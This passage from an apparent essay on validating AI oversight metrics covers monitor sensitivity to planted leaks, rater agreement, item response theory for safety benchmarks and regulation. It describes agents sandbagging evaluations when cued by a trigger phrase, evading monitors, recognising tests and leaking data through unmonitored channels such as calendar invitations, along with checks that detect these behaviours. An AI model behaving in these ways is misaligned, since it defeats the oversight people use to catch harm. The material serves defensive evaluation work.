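Past incidents make better seeded cases than invented ones because they are real, but they include only the kinds of harm that somebody noticed. Hired attackers can add cases designed to get past the monitor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar approach, with fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits by people who try to make the model misbehave.

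The team can also measure how much the monitor depends on familiar cases. It keeps one type of leak, such as calendar invitations, secret from the engineers who tune the monitor, and then tests the monitor on it. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the familiar types but 30% of the secret one. If three in ten real leaks are as unfamiliar as the secret type, the monitor's sensitivity to real leaks is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30%, or 72%, and the claim of at least 80% is false. Nobody knows the true proportion of unfamiliar leaks, but the team can calculate that the claim is false if the proportion is more than one in six.

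## Testing a metric against other measures

When the team plants a leak, it knows the right answer because it wrote the case. For real actions, someone has to decide which were harmful, and a second person may disagree. If they disagree often, their labels are a poor standard for judging a monitor.

### Agreement between raters

Suppose two reviewers independently label the same 1,000 actions:

| | Second reviewer: harmful | Second reviewer: harmless |
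|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: harmful | 1 | 10 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 10 | 979 |

Two reviewers judge 1,000 actions and agree on 980 of them, or 98%. Each calls 11 actions harmful, but only one action is on both lists. Two reviewers who each picked 11 actions at random would also agree about 98% of the time, because nearly all the actions would be on neither list.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

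κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In the example, pₑ is 0.011² + 0.989², or about 0.978, so kappa is only 0.08.

The reviewers could still be careful. Suppose each catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one action in a thousand is harmful, they will produce almost exactly this table. On a sample in which half the actions were harmful, the same two people would have a kappa of 0.80. The low kappa still reflects a real problem with the labels, since most of the actions that either reviewer called harmful were harmless. A third person could settle the 20 disputed cases in an hour or two.

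Noisy labels also weaken every later comparison. If the errors in two measures are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. Suppose a monitor's score has a reliability of 0.9, the audit labels have 0.4, and the true correlation is 0.80. The company will observe about 0.48, and may replace a good monitor because of bad labels.

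AI raters have the same problem. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a comparison by Gurram in which a text-matching check agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.049, close to chance. Text matching is perfectly repeatable, but a check for the word "Paris" will pass an answer that says Paris is not the capital. A single AI judge reached 0.567 and a panel of three reached 0.432, while two humans agreed with each other at 0.835. Experts can also disagree badly: on one measure, three psychiatrists who rated the safety of AI responses about mental health agreed less than chance would predict. In that situation, deciding what "safe" means is more useful than hiring more raters.

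*Measurement Without Validity* mainly argues that weaknesses in an evaluation multiply. It rates the validity of an evaluation's tasks, simulated users and judging from 0 to 1, and treats the product of the three ratings as an upper limit on overall validity. An evaluation rated 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 could have an overall validity of at most 0.42.

The limit does not always hold. Suppose a judge passes 75% of good work and 25% of bad work, whichever agent produced it. If half the work is good, the judge's kappa with the truth is 0.5, so the formula caps the validity at 0.5. But each agent's measured pass rate is 0.25 + 0.5 × its true rate, so with enough tasks the random mistakes average out and the scores rank the agents correctly. Mistakes that favour one agent would not average out. The paper presents the limit as a concept, not a theorem, and cannot calculate it for any of the benchmarks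 it examines. Its weaker claim that a good judge does not make up for unrealistic tasks still holds.

In its survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. This count is well supported, because the author and three AI models coded the papers separately and their agreement was 0.834 on a scale similar to kappa. The larger claim, that the statistic was missing, incomplete or unsuitable in about 80% of the papers, is less secure. The four raters' figures ranged from 61% to 84%, and their agreement was about 0.55, below the 0.67 that the paper recommends even for exploratory work.

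### A matrix of constructs and methods

Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two constructs with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. A strong correlation between different measures of the same construct is convergent evidence, and a weaker correlation between measures of different constructs is discriminant evidence.

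Suppose a company has 60 teams that use agents. An AI judge reads the transcripts and scores each team for harmful conduct and for volume of activity. Human auditors score the same two things from customers' accounts and other records. The correlations below are invented:

| | Harm (AI judge) | Volume (AI judge) | Harm (human audit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (AI judge) | 0.70 | | |
| Harm (human audit) | 0.30 | 0.15 | |
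| Volume (human audit) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The judge's harm score should correlate most strongly with the auditors' harm score, but that correlation is 0.30, lower than its correlations with the auditors' volume score (0.40) and the judge's own volume score (0.70). A judge that tends to score long transcripts as more harmful would produce this pattern. Greater harm by busy teams is an unlikely explanation, because the auditors' harm and volume scores correlate at only 0.15.

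Before concluding that the judge is at fault, the company should check how reliable the audit is. If the reliabilities are 0.9 for the judge and 0.4 for the audit, the correlation of 0.30 between their harm scores becomes 0.50 after correction, which is still below 0.70. With only 60 teams, the true value of the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.51. The company could next have the judge score excerpts of equal length and see whether the correlation with volume disappears.

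The problem is common in published benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which produced usable rankings. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models quite differently. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When the researchers grouped the formats into just two categories, AI-judged and everything else, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

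These benchmarks do not cover every combination of concept and format, so the effects of the two are hard to separate completely. A comparison within the bias benchmarks separates them better. A benchmark's scores for gender bias correlated more strongly with its own scores for racial bias than with another benchmark's scores for gender bias.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the question doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly.

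The choice of a second method matters because two AI judges may share habits. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main standard. It also used AI judges, but no judge rated models from its own developer.

### Item response theory

Correlations between total scores can hide large differences between questions. Item response theory, which testing organisations use to build exams, estimates the properties of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes a question is

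P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability. In a safety benchmark, a pass usually means a safe response, so θ is a tendency to respond safely. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance rises around that point.

On a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0.5 passes 73% of the time and a model with an ability of −0.5 passes 27% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, they pass 56% and 44% of the time, so their answers are much weaker evidence of which model is safer.

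Looking at individual questions can also expose a bad answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists a question asking why brown rice cannot speak correct English. The answer key ranks a response that invented a slang meaning for "brown rice" above one that correctly pointed out that the question made no sense.

Differential item functioning occurs when a question works differently for two groups of models. To detect it, evaluators match the models by overall ability and compare the groups' pass rates on that question. If models from one developer pass it more often than equally able models from another, something besides overall ability is affecting the answers.

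Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tried this on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to get models to do harmful things. They used 398 questions and results from 81 models. Among models matched on total score, OpenAI's and Anthropic's still differed on 13 questions. When the researchers scored direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text separately, the two companies' models still differed on only one question.

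The single score probably caused most of the flags. One model may be strict about copyright and lax about direct requests, while another is the reverse. They can have the same total and still differ on nearly every copyright question. But Stewart and colleagues warn that scoring each kind of question separately can also hide real differences between developers, so the result does not prove that there are none.

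A difference in average safety is not enough for a question to be flagged. Closed models passed 78% of the questions and open models passed 51%, but the researchers flagged no questions after matching models by ability.

### Three factors, and a test for unusual caution

The largest study of this kind on safety came from the UK AI Security Institute and two independent researchers in August 2026. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected 192 models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the differences. For this step they had complete results for 134 models.

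A single "safety" factor explained 47% of the variance, while three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness, and contextual harm) explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models with higher ability on HarmBench tended to have lower ability on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). If an average safety score includes more tests of refusal than of unnecessary refusal, a developer could therefore raise it by making a model refuse more of everything. Anyone who uses a simple average is implicitly deciding how much a needless refusal matters.

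The researchers also tested a way to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs differently in an evaluation. Sandbagging often means hiding an ability, but here the researchers made models look safer than they normally are by telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models were cautious throughout, some only in their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

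A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total looks normal. The researchers set a threshold at which this check would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models:

| How the model sandbagged | Share flagged by the unusual-pattern check |
|---|---|
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| Only in its weakest category | 90% |
| On every question | 35% |

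A model that is more cautious on every question looks like a model with a higher ability, so its pattern is not unusual. To catch such models, the researchers gave models 40 questions and compared each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. The two checks together caught between 94% and 97% of each type.

The second check needs an earlier score that reflects the model's actual ability. If a model has recognised every test since its release and behaved well each time, its ability will appear stable. The study also used prompts to make models sandbag, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to evade these checks may be harder to catch. Their results are more immediately useful for the simpler problem of confirming that a company is still serving the model that evaluators tested. They correctly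 identified 13 of 14 models by comparing answers to 500 questions with earlier answers.

### Safety mixed with reasoning

*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the American research institute Ai2, allows for the answer to a question to depend on several abilities. It used results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, ten of which tested safety and six general reasoning. Without using these labels, it found two main dimensions that matched the two categories.

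Most benchmarks grouped with the measures their names suggested, but BBQ grouped mainly with general reasoning, as Desai and colleagues also found. So did WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. Models that reason better score lower on WMDP because it counts missing or withheld knowledge as the desired result, so a small, weak model can look safe.

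Some benchmarks combined safety and reasoning in one score. In WildJailbreak, harmful prompts mostly tested safety, while harmless prompts that check for unnecessary refusals mostly tested reasoning. HarmBench's copyright questions were much less related to safety than its other questions, which fits Stewart and colleagues' result.

Ai2 found two dimensions and the UK institute's study found three. These results are compatible because Ai2 included reasoning benchmarks, while the UK study had more varied tests of refusal and truthfulness. Factor analysis can only find differences that the chosen tests reveal. None of the eight benchmarks in the UK study tests whether an agent tries to avoid monitoring, so the analysis could not have found a factor for that.

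### Few models, many of them related

Psychologists developed these methods for thousands of mostly unrelated people. There are far fewer AI models, and many share a developer, training data or an earlier version. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and that models' abilities may form clusters. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), they found that estimates of a question's properties were poor with 30 test-takers.

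Related models provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Suppose 192 models came in families of eight, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. By the formula for repeated runs of a scenario, they would provide about as much information as 43 unrelated models.

Researchers have several partial answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used one half to choose the 25 most discriminating HarmBench questions. In the other half, those questions kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination, but this rose to 76% when the researchers changed the method to pull extreme estimates towards typical values. Desai and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole families of models instead of single models. They also found similar results for models released before and after October 2024.

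Another answer is to simulate data from the fitted model and check whether the method recovers the values used to generate the data. Bulut did this with 160 artificial leaderboards for coding agents, and the estimates of the agents' abilities correlated at 0.99 with the true values. Because such a simulation assumes the model is right, it can show whether there is enough data but can't test the model itself.

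The objection that models are not a population is harder to answer. A psychologist who tests a random sample of adults can draw conclusions about adults in general, but nobody can draw a random sample of the models that companies will release next year. Still, a company deciding whether to use a particular model only needs the questions to work for that model as they did for earlier ones, and it can partly check this by looking for unusual answer patterns. Despite its title, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also allows for this kind of work, since it accepts existing tools if researchers calibrate them for machine-learning models.

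### From benchmarks to logs

Models on a benchmark usually all get the same questions, but in a company the finance team's agent may handle refunds while the sales team's agent writes emails. Average success rates can then rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and agent B at 98% and 60%. If nine in ten of A's tasks are easy and nine in ten of B's are hard, A's overall rate is about 91% and B's is about 64%, even though B is better at both kinds of task.

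Item response theory can correct for differences in difficulty when agents face different sets of tasks, but only if the sets overlap. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports that the method outperforms simple averages when systems face different tasks of unequal difficulty. The paper's experiments outside language used data generated from the two-parameter curve, which suits the method.

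Bulut's study shows how too little overlap makes it hard to separate two causes. A coding agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts. In 166 public runs of one benchmark, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. In the full data, models seemed to account for 53% of the variation in ability and scaffolds for 38%. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds did overlap, the figures were 81% and 14%, and the scaffolds' share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. A company whose teams each use a different agent, with different controls and different work, would find it even harder to tell whether the agent, the controls or the work caused a difference between teams.

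To apply the method to logs, the company would first have to define a recurring situation that can serve as a question, such as a chance to send a customer file to an outsider. It would need a record of every time this situation arose, including the times the agent behaved well, which a log of blocks omits. It would also need several agents to face the same situations under the same controls. Running 200 shared tasks in a sandbox each month would provide this.

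The company must also know why results are missing. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab advises that tables with systematic gaps need methods that account for how the gaps arose. If managers give the riskiest tasks only to the agent they trust most, the gaps depend on the property the company wants to measure.

### Predicting later incidents

A board cares more about incidents than about factors, so the company can test whether teams with bad scores go on to have more of them. It can record each team's score in January, keep the scores from the people who investigate incidents, and compare the teams at the end of the year. Safety benchmarks have not yet passed a test of this kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer questions does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

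Under-reporting can reverse the result. Suppose 100 teams with bad scores have 20 incidents, and 100 teams with good scores have 10. If every team reports half of its incidents, the company sees 10 and 5, and the ratio is still right. But suppose the teams with bad scores are also careless about reporting and report only 30%, while the others report 90%. The company then sees 6 and 9, and wrongly concludes that teams with good scores have more incidents.

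The opposite mistake happens when staff find incidents by following up the monitor's alerts. They find more incidents where the monitor flags more, so the flag rate will appear to predict incidents even if harm is equally common everywhere. An auditor avoids both problems by searching a random sample of work from both groups without seeing the scores.

The rarity of serious incidents is harder to deal with. If 2% of teams with bad scores and 1% of teams with good scores have a serious incident each year, the company would need about 2,300 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many. The company could pool its records with other companies, or test whether the scores predict milder events that share causes with serious ones, as leaks did with explosions at Texas City.

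Acting on the score also spoils the test. If managers put extra controls on the teams with bad scores, and the controls work, those teams may have no more incidents than the rest. The score would then look useless even though it had helped managers prevent incidents. To avoid this, a company could withhold the extra controls from some of those teams where the risk is only minor errors, but that would be hard to justify where the risk is serious harm.

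### Keeping every measure that passes

After these comparisons, a company may still have several plausible measures that give different results. In *Construct Validity*, the economists Dell and Rambachan (2026) suggest keeping every measure that meets a stated set of restrictions and reporting the range of results. Their restrictions express in numbers the kind of network that Cronbach and Meehl described.

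Suppose the company wants to know whether its agents' conduct has become more harmful since last month. Before looking at the answer, it requires any measure of harmful conduct to

- correlate at 0.40 or more with harm found by auditors
- correlate at no more than 0.30, in either direction, with volume of activity
- be at least 0.5 standard deviations higher for models that developers have trained to break rules than for ordinary models.

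It then tries five candidates, again with invented numbers. The last column is in standard deviations, so that the measures are comparable.

| Candidate | Correlation with audited harm | Correlation with volume | Gap for rule-breaking models | Passes? | Change since last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of blocked actions | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.2 | No | −0.4 |
| Blocked actions per 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.7 | Yes | −0.2 |
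| AI judge's harm score | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.8 | No | −0.3 |
| AI judge's score on excerpts of equal length | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.9 | Yes | +0.1 |
| Attempts to get round a block, per 1,000 actions | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.1 | Yes | +0.3 |

The three measures that pass form the admissible set. Their estimates of the change in conduct range from −0.2 to +0.3, so the company cannot tell whether conduct improved or got worse. A manager who saw only the number of blocked actions would have reported a clear improvement. The full range should be wider, because each correlation and each change is an estimate, and a measure near a threshold could pass or fail by chance.

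The admissible set depends on which candidates the company tries and which thresholds it picks. If nobody thinks of counting calendar invitations, every measure in the set may miss them. Dell and Rambachan also warn that AI makes it easy to generate new measures, so analysts can keep trying until one gives the result they want. They recommend reporting by how much each measure passes or fails each restriction, so readers can see what other thresholds would change. For example, if the company lowered its first threshold from 0.40 to 0.30, the set would stay the same, because both rejected measures also correlate too strongly with volume. But raising it to 0.50 would remove blocked actions per 1,000, and both remaining measures would show conduct getting worse.

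Borsboom and colleagues would require evidence that harmful conduct causes the scores, and passing the restrictions does not provide it. The restrictions also rely on other measurements, such as the audit, which need evidence of their own. Dell and Rambachan advise using a few restrictions based on well-established measures, at least some of which come from a different method. For this company, a more reliable audit would probably help settle last month's question more than a sixth candidate would.

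## What a weak metric may be used for

The company with three admissible measures cannot tell whether its agents' conduct got better or worse last month. It still has to decide whether to investigate and whether people should keep reviewing what the agents do. The same metric can be good enough for the first decision but too weak for the second, because a mistake about review does more harm.

Suppose that in any month there is a 5% chance that something has gone seriously wrong, such as a new version of the agent leaking customer data. The company counts attempts to get round a block. The count rises sharply in 60% of the months with a problem and in 20% of the months without one. After a sharp rise, the chance of a problem is

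(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%

and after a month with no sharp rise it is about 2.6%.

An investigation costs £5,000 and would prevent £50,000 of damage if there is a problem, so it is worth doing when the chance of a problem is above 10%. A sharp rise in the count takes that chance from 5% to 14%, which is enough to justify investigating. Ending human review for a month would also save £5,000, but if there is a problem, it would let through £500,000 of damage that the reviewers would have stopped, so it is worth doing only when the chance of a problem is below 1%. Even a quiet month leaves the chance at 2.6%, so the company should keep its reviewers whatever the count does. For a quiet month to justify ending review, the count would have to rise in about 85% of the months with a problem, with no more false alarms than now.

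The answer also depends on how effective the reviewers are. If they stopped only 14% of the damage, close to the rate at which developers refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's study, ending review would let through an extra £70,000 of damage in a bad month. The break-even chance would then be about 7%, so the company could end review in quiet months, though it would probably gain more by improving the review.

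### Four uses of a metric

The evidence that a metric needs grows as people rely on it more:

| Use | Evidence the metric needs | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a trend | A complete log, a fixed counting rule, and a note of changes in workload, controls and models | Someone spends an hour looking | Small, if other checks continue |
| Trigger a check | Signs from past incidents or planted cases that the metric moves more often when something is wrong | Staff lose a few days and may start to ignore alarms | The investigation starts late |
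| Set a limit | Known error near the limit, comparable conditions, and a check on how people respond to it | Harmless work stops | Risky work continues just inside the limit |
| Justify release or less human review | Measured sensitivity to each serious harm, outside tests, an upper bound on harm in realistic use, and an expiry date | A useful system stays out of use | Serious harm occurs with fewer people left to catch it |

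The compute thresholds in EU and American law look like limits but mostly trigger further checks, so a rough measure can serve.

A real limit needs better evidence because it treats agents on either side of it differently. Suppose the company restricts any agent with more than five blocked actions per 1,000. An agent with six blocks in its first 1,000 actions could have a long-run rate anywhere from about 3 to 13, so the rule will restrict some agents whose long-run rate is below the limit. The teams running these agents will also have a reason to find routes that no control covers.

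For the first two uses, a weak metric is usually better than none, since even a count that missed 40% of the bad months was worth having. It is not better than none when it leads people to do less of something more useful, as when an improving injury rate kept BP's executives from stepping in at Texas City.

### What the EU AI Act and NIST require

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. An agent that issues refunds would probably fall outside that category. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI systems.

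| Rule | What it requires or recommends | When it applies | Does it call for evidence that an oversight metric tracks its construct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No |
| Article 14 | People can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to stop it | The same dates | Not explicitly |
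| Article 72 | The provider collects and reviews experience of the system in use, following a written plan | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect before the later dates | No |
| NIST's Measure function | Organisations choose metrics for the most significant risks, record what they cannot measure, and gather feedback on how well the measurement works | Voluntary | In part |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to these later dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not move Article 72, which is in a different chapter, but Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* therefore gives December 2027 as the start for the first group of high-risk systems. A system already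 on the market by its group's start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act concerns which events a system can record, such as those that help to identify risks. For some biometric systems, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. It need not include what those people looked at or how long they took. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from the way people exercise oversight.

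Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more useful to a regulator who wants evidence of validity. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which a provider could hardly prove with a count of approvals, but it does not say what evidence would be enough. Article 72, in Chapter IX, offers a better opportunity because it now requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission could fill much of the gap by adding a question to that template about how the provider knows that each metric tracks the risk it is named after.

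Article 10(2)(d) of the Act comes closer to the idea of a construct, because it covers assumptions about what data measure and represent. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points to this article. It also notes that NIST's Playbook, a companion guide to the framework, distinguishes construct, internal and external validity and discusses proxies for traits such as honesty. Both the article and the Playbook mainly concern the AI system and its data, so a company could carefully validate a hiring model without ever checking whether its override rate measures anything about the people supervising it.

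NIST's framework also covers whether measurement itself works. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, reproduce its wording, which includes gathering and assessing "feedback about efficacy of measurement". They also advise developers to keep tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure, which is useful advice for anyone whose dashboard shows only what the software logs.

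Following a governance framework does not guarantee lower risk. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had a language model play four roles at a lender, from system owner to senior executive, and apply NIST's framework to difficult cases. Most of the 120 responses turned the framework into sensible activity for the role, but that activity less often reached someone with the authority to change anything. It plausibly reduced risk only when it did useful governance work and the framework also fitted the system well. The framework fitted a conventional loan-scoring model better than an AI assistant whose risks depend on how staff use it. The study is weak evidence about real lenders because a language model both played the roles and scored the answers. Still, it identifies a failure that no validity study of the metric would catch, in which an accurate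 warning goes to someone who cannot act on it.

### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to write a "validity case" for each important claim that they base on an AI system's output. It is related to a safety case but concerns what the institution says it knows. Their main example is an employer whose model predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to reject those applicants automatically. The model may predict retention well, but people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers, so accurate predictions do not show that the score measures diligence. They also do not show that rejecting people with low scores would improve recruitment.

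The institution would have to substantiate the claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and give people an effective way to challenge and correct it. An assessor then reaches one of four findings, each with its own consequence. The examples in the last column apply these findings to AI agents.

| Finding | What the institution must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Restate or withdraw it | "Our agents are safe" |
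| The claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the use or hold off | "Our reviewers stop most fraudulent refunds", supported only by an approval rate |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | "A sharp rise in attempts to get round blocks is worth investigating" |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the use, find out how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions | "A monitor examines every action", after testers find agents missing from the log |

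If a company ended human review because of a coverage figure that turns out to be wrong, it has to correct the dashboard and recheck what the agents did without review. Companies could easily overlook the second step. Mukundan and colleagues add that restrictions on a metric's use belong in the interface and in staff procedures, because a warning in the technical documentation may change nothing. A dashboard could show the note "Use this to choose what to investigate, not to reduce review" beside the number.

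They derive these duties from a 2017 privacy judgment by India's Supreme Court, which connects privacy with people's dignity and autonomy. That reasoning does not directly apply to a count of what software agents did. But customers whose data an agent leaks also have an interest in whether the company had good grounds for trusting the agent.

A measure of safety in general is largely impossible to validate, because people disagree about which harms matter and more data will not settle that disagreement. This is the reason for the first finding. Narrower claims can be tested. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and researchers compared the system's results with eye specialists' judgments. This evidence supports using the system to detect the disease in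 similar photographs, but using it to guide treatment in a particular clinic needs further evidence.

Part of the objection still holds, because no list of narrow claims amounts to "safe". Someone still has to decide whether the list covers enough. But people who define safety differently can often agree on a decision. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the same action would be justified under every interpretation the evidence allows. For the company with three conflicting measures, investigating is sensible whichever is right, because it does little harm if conduct has improved, but reducing human review would be hard to defend if conduct has got worse.

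The proposal is untested, and it states that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. Much depends on the assessor, because the proposal sets no general accuracy threshold and the standard is meant to vary with how severe an error is and whether it can be reversed. It calls for independent assessors where the consequences are severe or the institution has a reason to favour one answer.

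### Confidence and expiry dates

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, express the idea of a graded standard as a rule. An organisation should take a decision D only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

where Conf(D | E) is its confidence that the evidence E justifies the decision, and τ(D) is a threshold that depends on the costs of being wrong. The organisation must set the threshold before it looks at the evidence. The "evaluability gap" is the situation in which confidence falls short of the threshold.

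Two organisations can have the same score and still differ in what they may do. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals where the same diagnostic system is 94% accurate. One introduced it through a randomised trial, records when doctors disagree with it and watches for changes in its errors. The other let doctors use it as they liked and knows only its accuracy. Only the first hospital has good grounds to say that the system improves on what doctors did before.

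They particularly emphasize calibration, which means that people are right as often as their stated confidence implies. If a company makes 20 decisions with 95% confidence, about one should prove wrong. If it is right only 65% of the time, about seven will. Even a short record could therefore expose serious overconfidence, if the mistakes come to light. Major safety decisions are rare and their failures may stay hidden, so a company could practise on smaller forecasts, such as how many planted leaks its monitor will catch next month. This tests the forecasters' judgment, though people who forecast leaks well may still be overconfident about rarer disasters.

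Evidence also goes out of date. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with confidence that starts at 95% and decays exponentially at a rate of 0.05 a month. The same test results could then support a release decision with an 80% threshold for about three and a half months, and a low-effort check with a 60% threshold for about nine. They stress that real decay is often sudden. A new model, a new tool or a change in the monitor's rules can make last week's test irrelevant, so an expiry date should come with a list of events that end the approval early.

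The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether organisations that follow it make better decisions. It also does not cover evidence that someone can manipulate. This is a serious omission for agents that may recognise tests or evade monitors, because an organisation could then base its confidence on evidence the agent has distorted.

Repeated validation costs money, and small firms may say they cannot afford it. If planting a case takes ten minutes and reading a flagged action takes three, an audit with 200 planted cases and 400 flags would take about 53 hours. That is trivial for a large company but a burden for a firm of five people, which needs just as many cases for the same precision. The EU's amendments let smaller firms use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, but their systems must still provide the same level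 of protection.

Sharing the testing would help more than exempting small firms. The seller of a monitor can test it once for all its customers, and each customer can plant a few test cases to check that the monitor covers that customer's agents. Mukundan and colleagues divide responsibility in a similar way, and warn that the seller's evidence cannot replace a check on local use. A firm that cannot do even this can use the metric in a way that needs less evidence. It can treat the metric as a prompt to investigate, keep a person in charge of refunds, and give its agents no access to the customer database.

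### Noticing when a metric has worn out

An expiry date forces a review of a metric, but the reviewers may be the people who benefit from keeping it. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco ask how oversight bodies could discover that their own instruments no longer work. They compare the problem to the Hubble Space Telescope, which was launched in 1990 with a mirror about two microns out of shape. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing equipment was also faulty, and there was no effective independent check.

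They propose three principles. "Reflexive oversight" means regularly asking whether the categories still make sense, who is being harmed and what would count as failure. "Metrics pluralism" means keeping several measures that constrain one another instead of combining them into one score, so a gain in accuracy cannot hide a loss in fairness. "Learning from metric decay" means studying why a metric failed before replacing it. For example, if agents start sending customer details through calendar invitations, a company could add a rule for invitations and keep counting blocked attempts. It would learn more by also asking why it had assumed its controls covered every way data could leave.

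The essay lists several signs that a metric is decaying: scores suddenly approach the maximum, differences between the best systems shrink, gains on a test fail to appear in real use, or test material turns up in training data. For an operational metric, a company could recalculate its correlation with the results of a random audit each quarter. If the correlation drops from 0.45 to 0.10, the metric has probably stopped being useful, even if the reported results are better than ever.

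To make institutions act on such signs, Gasser and colleagues recommend periodic independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses that make a benchmark invalid unless someone revalidates it. They cite US guidance on AI medical devices, under which a company states in advance how it may change a device and how it will validate the changes.

Their diagnosis is somewhat too pessimistic. They describe models as learning from an evaluation while it is taking place, and treat the decay of every metric as inevitable. Usually a model learns from a test only if its developer trains on the results or uses them to choose the next version. A regulator can therefore slow the decay by keeping some test cases secret and withholding detailed scores, but cannot stop it altogether, because models can recognise tests they have never seen.

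The remedies can also be abused. A company that uses several measures can publicise whichever has improved, so it should state beforehand which result will trigger which action. A sunset clause lets it drop a metric just as the results get worse. Running the old and new metrics side by side for a few months would make that harder and show whether an apparent improvement came from the agents or from the change of measure.
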